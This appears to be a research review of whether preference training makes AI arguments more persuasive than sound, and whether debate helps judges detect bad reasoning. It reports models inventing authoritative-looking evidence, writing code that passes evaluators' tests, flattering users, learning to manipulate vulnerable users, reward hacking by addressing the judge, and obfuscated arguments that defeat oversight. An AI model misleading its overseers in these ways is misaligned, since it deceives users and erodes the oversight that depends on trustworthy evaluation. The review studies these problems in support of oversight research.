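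*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* describes the test that the other papers lack. A model gives a moral argument, the researchers identify its argumentation scheme, and the model must answer that scheme's critical questions. The researchers score the answers and track whether the model sticks to its commitments. Because the scheme determines the questions, this is fairer than letting an opponent choose the objections, and a model can't pass just by refusing to concede.

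The method covers moral reasoning, and no study appears to have used it on arguments whose effect on readers was also known. Such a study would show whether the arguments that persuade people most are also the ones with the best answers. The scorer would have to be able to check those answers, because if the board asks whether Lee has studied teenagers, a model can invent a study as fluently as it wrote the original argument.

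## Does training on human preferences make arguments more convincing without making them better?

Robinson and colleagues suspected that preference training was one reason the models in PERSUASIO were more persuasive than sound, but they did not test this. Testing it requires comparing the same model before and after training and determining whether its arguments improved or only became more convincing. An experiment published in 2024 attempted this with human evaluators. Later researchers found serious faults in its setup, and the dispute is over how much of the result still holds.

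### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three scores that a model's output can receive:

- **Correctness** is what developers want, such as a right answer or a program that works. Establishing it can take experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training on a large scale.
- **Approval** is what a person with limited time says about the output.
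- **The training reward** is usually a reward model's prediction of what people would say. Training raises only this score directly.

Developers hope that reward, human approval and correctness all rise together. But if hurried people overlook errors in confident prose, the reward model will probably give confident prose a high score. Training can then raise the reward and people's approval without improving correctness.

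A formula shows when this happens. Preference training typically aims for the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem:

π_new(y) = π_old(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z.

Here π_old(y) is the probability that the starting model writes the response y, r(y) is the reward for y, β is how strongly training favors high-reward responses, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Correctness does not appear in the formula, so training can change how often responses are correct only if the reward is related to correctness.

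Suppose a model writes arguments about when schools should open. Half of them reach the right conclusion, and within each half, 50% are polished and 50% are plain. Hurried readers can't check the conclusions, so they approve 80% of the polished arguments and 40% of the plain ones, whether or not the conclusion is right. The reward model gives 1 to a polished argument and 0 to a plain one, and exp(β) = 4. The formula multiplies the weight of each polished argument by 4, so the polished share grows from 50% to 80%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the reward model also adds 1 for a right conclusion.

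| | Before training | Reward for polish only | Reward for polish and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments with a right conclusion | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Arguments that readers approve | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| Wrong arguments that readers approve | 60% | 72% | 72% |

Training that rewards both polish and correctness makes the model right much more often, but it also makes the remaining errors more convincing. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that errors are still as easy to spot.

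Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. When optimisation is weak, training changes the frequency of any trait by roughly β, the optimisation strength, times the covariance between the trait and the reward in the starting model's output. Traits that correlate with high reward therefore become more common, even if they didn't cause it. The proof assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks.

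### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with answers they could check automatically. The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average). The reading model started from Llama-2-7B and the programming model from DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which are both small models.

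The reading experiment had two versions. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The other used a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There wasn't enough human data to train a reward model for programming, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

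Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 questions.

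| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the model's errors became more convincing. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than a coin toss would have been.

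The evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions whether the answers were written before or after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain this result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's output, so a few gullible people didn't cause it either.

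### What changed in the arguments

Wen and colleagues also looked at how the reading model argued for wrong answers. It invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, while the later ones looked authoritative. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money, and supported this with what looked like quotations, full of figures about gains to the British and American economies. An evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. Even if the figures had been real, they would have been poor support, because gains to a national economy are weak evidence of publishers' income.

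Training also changed the structure of the arguments. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, whereas the trained model kept to its choice. The trained model made subtle mistakes about causes where the starting model had made obvious ones. It also picked fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even evaluators who went back to check. Consistency does improve an argument, so the changes weren't all cosmetic. But the premises were still unacceptable, and the arguments no longer had the obvious faults that a hurried reader would catch. Wen and colleagues give examples of these faults but don't count them, so it isn't clear how common each one was.

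Something similar happened with the programs. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while those from the starting model typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, yet it was the only one of the two to pass the evaluator's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on tests instead of following the logic.

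In an additional run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness alone and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Wrong outputs misled evaluators far less than after ordinary preference training. Because the training method was otherwise the same, this supports the view that the flawed reward had made wrong outputs more misleading.

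However, the reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they weren't sure. Since the reward depended only on the chosen answer, the training did not favour better arguments for that answer. A developer who rewards true conclusions may get more of them without getting better reasoning.

### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the reading experiment. They posted their findings in December 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and published them as an ICLR blog post in 2026. They had planned to build on the original work, but when they reran its code, they found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model had already answered B on 88.5% of questions.

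A likely reason is that the code gave the reward model the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the story they were about. The reward model could therefore favour an argument that sounded right without being able to check it against the story. The code also cut each story to a few hundred tokens, so the model in training saw only the opening. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. GPT-4o answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly from the full text, so these estimates are unlikely to be far off.

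Training could improve little except persuasiveness, because the model couldn't find the right answers and the reward model couldn't check answers in order to reward the correct ones. The original model was right about 52% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, on questions where guessing is right 50% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story and switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the instructions for both models. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. This is strong evidence that the original model failed to improve because of the setup, and that preference training can make a model more accurate when the relevant facts are available.

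It is much weaker evidence about whether the arguments became misleading. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they didn't measure whether people would accept the repaired model's wrong answers more often than the starting model's. The repaired model still got 28% of questions wrong, and those errors could have become more convincing even though there were fewer of them, as in the example with polished arguments. The new instructions may have helped prevent this, because they describe a check that marks whether each quotation matches the story and tell the reward model to distrust quotations that don't match.

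In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the new instructions but shortened the stories for the model again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They say that reward hacking disappeared, defining it here as a rising reward with falling correctness. This definition would miss a model whose accuracy stayed at chance while its arguments became steadily more persuasive. The run also fits badly with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, since the hacking disappeared while the text was still missing.

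Chandna and colleagues did not retest the other two settings. The task-specific reward model had no access to the stories either, so the same objection applies to its results. In the programming task, the study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues thought this could explain part of the programming result but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it. The programming result is therefore the most reliable part of the original study, though it concerns code rather than arguments.

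### The authors' reply

The LessWrong version includes a reply from the original authors, who say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real people with limited time can't check every argument against a long text. They add that popular training software often truncates texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They never prompted or rewarded the model for deceiving people, so they still consider the deception unintended. But they now call the study a "model organism", meaning an experiment that creates the conditions for a problem so researchers can study it.

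The reply is partly convincing. Like the school board, a reward model without the story has only the argument to go on. But the human evaluators had the story and three minutes to search it, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The judges' lack of time also doesn't explain why the model itself should be unable to find the answer. And the original paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning that the reward model lacked the story.

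The reading experiment is best understood as a study of what preference training does when neither the model nor the judge can tell what is true. Developers might face that situation on problems at the limit of a model's abilities, but the experiment doesn't show how often they do.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the loss of accuracy more directly, by openly rewarding persuasion. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the study, and most discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each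 turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection leaves the persuading model unchanged, but Shapira and colleagues show that it also makes any other trait that goes with a high reward more common in the replies people see.

Choosing replies this way made conversations with two Llama 3.1 models 2.32 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Fine-tuning the models instead on conversations that had worked well raised accuracy by 4.89 points and had no significant effect on persuasion.

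Two versions of GPT-4o differed much more. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to the later stages of OpenAI's training, because the two versions are thought to be the same size. OpenAI has not published the details of that training, so the comparison can't show whether human preferences contributed to the gap.

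False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Conversations persuaded people more when they contained more checkable claims, and models that made many claims got more of them wrong. Inaccuracy probably accompanied high reward without causing it. If so, a developer could try to remove the false claims and keep much of the persuasive effect. Costello and colleagues partly managed this by telling a model to be accurate.

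Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims but not the inferences drawn from them, so the less accurate premises don't prove that the arguments were worse overall. A reply with eight true claims and two false ones may support its conclusion better than a reply with only three claims, all true.

### What raters approve of

Misleading arguments can win rewards only if people approve of things other than correctness and good reasoning. One of these is confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score the overall quality of model outputs while another group marked specific kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although they matter more to anyone relying on the answer.

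The researchers then had models write in an assertive or a hesitant tone, and carefully checked a sample of the outputs themselves. Crowd workers missed more of the factual errors in assertive outputs than in hesitant ones. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but that doesn't show whether sounding sure raised the scores or good answers sounded surer. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs people rated equally good. This fits the theory, but it is only one model, and it differed from the others in many ways.

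Raters may also reward agreement. A model is called sycophantic when it affirms a user's mistaken belief. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters in a dataset from Anthropic were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. This suggests that a model trained on such ratings would tend to judge the school argument too favorably for a parent who already wants a 10 a.m. start.

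The strength of the tendency depends on the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured it in three datasets and found a weak overall preference for agreement. People often favoured responses that validated the user in Chatbot Arena and the Anthropic dataset, but often disfavoured them in Community Alignment. Agreement is the right response when the user is right, but a reward model that learns from many such cases could learn the cruder rule that agreement is good in itself and apply it to users who are wrong.

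### What reward models add

Reward models reproduce people's preferences and also develop some of their own. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models on questions with known answers. Four of the models were at or near the top of a standard ranking.

All five gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". They also picked the correct answer over a wrong one 22.6% less often on average when such a phrase was added to the correct answer. In Toulmin's terms, the phrase is a qualifier, and an argument from weak evidence ought to have one. A model trained on these scores would tend to drop the "probably" from the school argument. The evidence would be no stronger, so the conclusion would be less justified.

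All five reward models were also sycophantic. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The best reward model then scored the user's answer above the correct one in 24% of cases, and the worst did so in 63%. The older model in the group gave long answers higher scores, as many early reward models did, but several newer ones had the opposite bias and scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

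Some of these faults are easier to repair than others. Fein and colleagues reduced the reward model's length and hedging biases by removing the directions in its activations that tracked them, with little loss of accuracy on a general test. The same method failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for length is most likely to shift the training pressure towards agreement and expressed confidence.

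Human evaluation is more likely to catch a reward model's bias when people don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human raters and found that the reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did, but favoured agreement about as much. People may well notice and complain if training fills a model's arguments with jargon, but they will approve if it makes the arguments more agreeable, so human evaluation is unlikely to reveal that problem.

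### How large is the effect in ordinary training?

Chandna and colleagues accept that, in theory, optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people. They say the problem has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested the incentive in simulations. Even when only a very small minority of simulated users gave harmful behaviour good ratings, models could learn to recognise those users and behave harmfully only with them.

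Feedback from users is probably riskier than feedback from paid annotators, because users rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since a rater who believes the mistake in the prompt will like a response that repeats it. They did not test this, but it gives developers a reason to have someone else rate the responses.

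The incentive therefore remains after the re-examination, but its usual size is unknown. The 24-point rise in accepted errors on the reading task is a poor estimate because the setup left the model so little else to improve. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model targeted only persuasion, and using it lowered accuracy by about two points. Using it to choose replies from models that developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, raised persuasion by only 0.63 points on average. None of these figures measures the effect of training on ratings of general helpfulness.

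Preference training can also make a model less likely to agree with a user's false belief. For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with such a belief and 64 that corrected it. Agreement received the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring response from a growing number of candidates made agreement more common. The same procedure made agreement rarer on prompts where correction scored higher. A model that had gone through full preference training was more sycophantic overall than the version before it, so in that case the increase in agreement on some prompts seems to have outweighed the decrease on others.

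None of these studies scored the cogency of the same model's arguments before and after preference training. They measured correct answers, accurate claims or agreement with the user instead, and a model could improve on all of these while still giving weak reasons for true conclusions. Rewarding the quality of the argument itself would target cogency more directly, but that would depend on raters or model judges who can recognise good reasoning.

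## Does a debate between models help a judge recognise bad reasoning?

A judge can reward good reasoning only if they can recognise it, and debate is meant to help them do so. An equally capable opponent has an incentive to point out any flaw in a model's argument, so the judge only needs to follow the exchange. In experiments, judges often choose the right answer more reliably after a debate than after hearing one model, mainly when the debaters have evidence that the judge can't see. Few of these experiments recorded whether the judge also noticed what was wrong with the losing argument.

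### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate between models in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Training rewards the winner. The debates aren't needed after training, because a model that has learned to expect a false answer to lose should give a true one from the start.

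In an example from Irving and colleagues, two models debate where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange leaves out almost everything one could say about the two places, but they argue that it can still be good evidence, because each side chooses its strongest reply at every turn and a side that has to change the subject loses. The judge decides who wins, unlike in Prakken's persuasion dialogues, where a speaker loses by conceding or retracting.

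The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An example from mathematics shows how this could be true even when the judge can check very little. Suppose a debater claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000 (there are 168), and the judge can only test one number at a time. The debater must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and answers 95 up to 500 and 75 above it. The true counts are 95 and 73, so the opponent points to the upper half. The debater then has to split that half, and the opponent points to the part with the false count. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, say 703, which the debater has to call prime. The judge divides it by 19, gets 37, and rules against the debater.

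Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve and to check. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge accepts the argument x about the question q after hearing the reply y, and 0 otherwise. In a debate with one argument and one reply, the first speaker can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is an argument x that the judge accepts whatever the reply. This is close to the dialectical standard, by which an argument is good if it can survive the objections to it. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" and lets the same judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead a judge with little computing power to the right answer on any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited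 number of turns. Without an opponent, the judge could settle only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake at the last step. Irving and colleagues call the proof an analogy and say it is an empirical question whether lies are harder to defend in a particular setting.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

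The first tests in ordinary language were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two studies with human debaters and judges, using reading questions from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports better results from longer debates in which the judge couldn't read the story at all. Most of the participants were members of New York University's debating team. Debaters could read the story and quote short passages from it, and the software marked each quotation as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

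The study also introduced a comparison called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The expert has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst-case version of preference training, where a model may argue for something false and nobody contradicts it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar setup with model debaters. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments and a program chose the most persuasive. The table gives the judges' accuracy in both studies. Guessing would be right half the time.

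| Judges | Debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% | Michael and colleagues |
| People | GPT-4 | Not tested | 80% | 78% | Michael and colleagues |
| People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | Khan and colleagues |
| Models | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | Khan and colleagues |

With GPT-4, debate made no difference to how often judges were right, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. When GPT-4 argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one. When human consultants defended a wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. The case for debate is therefore stronger when the model is good at deceiving people.

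Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Model judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. This is because debaters gained more from the selection when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. This result is the best evidence for Irving and colleagues' assumption, and it suggests that training a model to persuade may be less harmful when an opponent can reply.

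However, the judges seem to have relied more on the quotations than on the arguments. In one test, Khan and colleagues let the debaters only argue, only quote, or do both. Model judges were most accurate when the debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judges less accurate because it helped the side with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct. Their experiment shows that competition between debaters gives judges useful evidence, but it gives less support to the claim that judges can tell good reasoning from bad.

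### When the judge sees the same evidence

When a judge can read everything the debaters can, only the debaters' reasoning can help the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested judges with and without this access on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with weaker models judging Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, on every task. The researchers consider consultancy an easy baseline to beat because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the judge lacked the text that the debaters could read, and gave little or no advantage on the other tasks.

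They therefore also let the models choose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only a consultant believed it equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when an opponent helps a judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers measured the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and wrong solutions. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked something out for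 itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Right verdicts the judge had checked, without critic | Right verdicts the judge had checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
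| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are not statistically significant, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify in the three successful pairs, but mostly summarised what the critic had said in the other two. The gpt-oss judge checked less with a critic than without one.

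The critics in the two unsuccessful pairs were also no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, so they could offer little help. Because both conditions failed together, we can't tell from five pairs which one mattered more. Elasky and colleagues also found that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that later rebuttals changed few verdicts. This suggests that, on tasks like these, the long exchange Irving and colleagues imagined adds little to a single good objection.

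### Judges who already have an opinion

The people in the story experiments had no views about the stories, but recent trials have used questions on which people already have beliefs, as most of the school board would about school hours. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy.

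*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a study of 507 people and ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners. The researchers chose judges so that about half started with the wrong general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. After an ordinary debate, the judges' accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

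The improvement may look larger than it is because the debate group started below 50%. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 after the debate, and 92 coin tosses would give at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. The debate evidently moved people away from wrong answers, but it left them little better than guessing. Groups did better when they voted after reading the debate and gave confident members more weight. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with one another before answering didn't help further.

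Results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers gave them no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite significant), and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of identical models tended to conform when they discussed their verdicts. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right starting belief gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the wrong one adopted the right answer in only 17.7%. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

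Adding an opponent does not stop presentation from influencing the judge either. In a study of 369 people, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that how a side presented its case could shift verdicts towards that side, whether or not it was right.

### Training models by debate

All of these experiments used debate to judge already-trained models, but the original proposal was to train models by debate. Early attempts had modest results. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, training debaters against copies of themselves on the reading questions raised judge accuracy by about 4%, and a project in which models debated code in front of people who couldn't program had mostly negative findings.

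In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was right, without an answer key, and its verdict was the reward. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic received whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

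Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to sound authoritative, skip steps, and write comments as if it were the judge. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. In practice, the stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't know when to stop training.

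The critic did not become a reliable guide to the reasoning. Late in training, it sometimes pointed out steps that the solver had skipped and sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic often invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won nearly every time by writing more. The researchers also used the answer key to train a critic to convince the judge of the true verdict, but it learned slowly, which shows that even a critic that knows the truth can struggle to convince a weak judge.

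### A right verdict is not a flaw found

Nearly all of these studies score the judge's final answer. A judge can get that answer right without seeing where an argument fails. A quotation may decide the question, the debater arguing for the wrong answer may lie clumsily, or the judge may go along with a critic that is usually right.

Michael and colleagues came closer to examining this by classifying the causes of the judges' mistakes. The published percentages correspond to 24 debates with a wrong verdict, and each wrong verdict could have several causes.

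| What went wrong | Debates |
|---|---|
| The debater with the right answer missed important evidence | 11 |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the debater with the right answer | 9 |
| The other debater appealed to a false intuition of the judge's | 7 |
| The judge stopped after a single round | 6 |
| The debater with the right answer didn't respond to the opponent | 5 |

Better debaters could fix the most common problem, but they would help less with the second, because in those nine debates someone had already made the point and the judge overlooked it. Khan and colleagues also read transcripts of debates that ended in wrong verdicts, and mostly found weak arguments and badly chosen quotations from the side with the right answer. Because both teams analysed only wrong verdicts, we don't know how many right verdicts rested on bad reasons. Elasky and colleagues did review right verdicts,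 but they recorded whether the judge had done some checking, not whether it had found the error.

Rewarding right answers can even discourage a judge from acting on a flaw. Suppose that 10 o'clock is the best time for the town's schools, and that the debater who defends it relies on Lee. The opponent points out that Lee has studied only adult shift workers. A board member who votes against the proposal because of this objection has judged the argument correctly but scores zero, while one who ignores the objection and votes for the proposal gets full marks.

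Kenton and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their 2026 training experiment, where the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. A judge who notices a faulty step can't conclude that the answer is wrong, because a faulty solution sometimes ends in the right number. The judge has to solve the problem independently, which is much harder than confirming that one step is wrong, so debate loses part of its appeal. In the example with primes, by contrast, finding the error settled the question, because a false total had to contain a false part.

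### Obfuscated arguments

The method used on the primes also fails if the opponent can't tell which part is false. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with identifying this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020. A debater with the wrong answer presents a long, complicated chain of reasoning, and the debater with the right answer can't find a short rebuttal.

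A model might argue that a 10 a.m. school start would double the town's income within thirty years. It gives 100 linked estimates, from bus fares through exam marks to adult earnings, and each looks reasonable. The opponent has seen many such forecasts and is confident that the total is far too high, but can't tell which estimate is wrong. The model that made the forecast may not be able to identify the error either, so questioning it may not reveal it. If just one estimate is badly wrong and the opponent picks one at random for the judge to examine, the judge has a 99% chance of missing the error.

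The judge has no good rule for such a case. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can find a fault, the false forecast wins. Rejecting every long argument that an opponent doubts would also reject correct ones, because an opponent can raise the same general doubt about a sound forecast with 100 steps. A lie is easier to defend than to refute here. Stronger debaters don't necessarily help, since a stronger model can also build a more complicated argument.

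The story experiments hardly test whether debate helps a judge recognise bad reasoning, because a few lines of the story usually decide the question. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that on harder questions both sides might make arguments too complex for the judge. They hope the judge would then at least report being unsure, but their judges were right only 88% of the time when they reported at least 95% confidence.

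### Prover–estimator debate

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to solve this problem. Elasky and colleagues describe its aim as reducing the risk of arguments that are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate. The two debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims that would together establish it.
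2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says that it is too high or too low.
4. The debaters repeat the process with that smaller claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The main change is that the estimator can cast doubt on the whole argument without locating the error. For example, it could give each of the 100 estimates in the income forecast a 99% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 estimates are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the forecast is more likely wrong than right.

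The prover can challenge one of the 99% figures as too low, but it doesn't know where the error is. Suppose it bets at fair odds, winning 1 point when the estimate it picks is right and losing 99 points when the estimate is wrong. If one estimate in 100 is wrong and the prover picks at random, it wins 1 point 99 times for each time it loses 99 points, so on average it gains nothing. To do better, it would have to know more than the estimator about which steps are sound, so a prover with a false claim can't gain from an error it can't find.

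The protocol comes with a mathematical guarantee that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. The guarantee's most important condition is stability: small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A chain of 100 steps is unstable, since lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers that of the conclusion from 100% to about 37%. An argument with separate lines of support can be stable. If three independent reasons would each be enough and each has a 90% chance of holding, the conclusion has a 99.9% chance, and lowering each reason to 89% barely changes that.

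An honest prover therefore has to find a stable argument for its claim, and some true claims may not have one that anybody can find. The income forecast, for example, could lose even if it is correct. This limitation may be acceptable for oversight, because a person has little reason to rely on an argument that fails if any one of 100 steps is slightly off. The estimator's probabilities must also be good enough that the prover can't find a mistake to exploit, and the person at the end has to judge the smallest claims correctly.

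Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that such guarantees in debate theory apply only once training has brought the debaters to a point where neither can improve its play. No real training run is sure to reach that point. The experiments described above all used simpler formats, so they give no direct evidence about how prover–estimator debate would perform.

### Arguing against one's own belief

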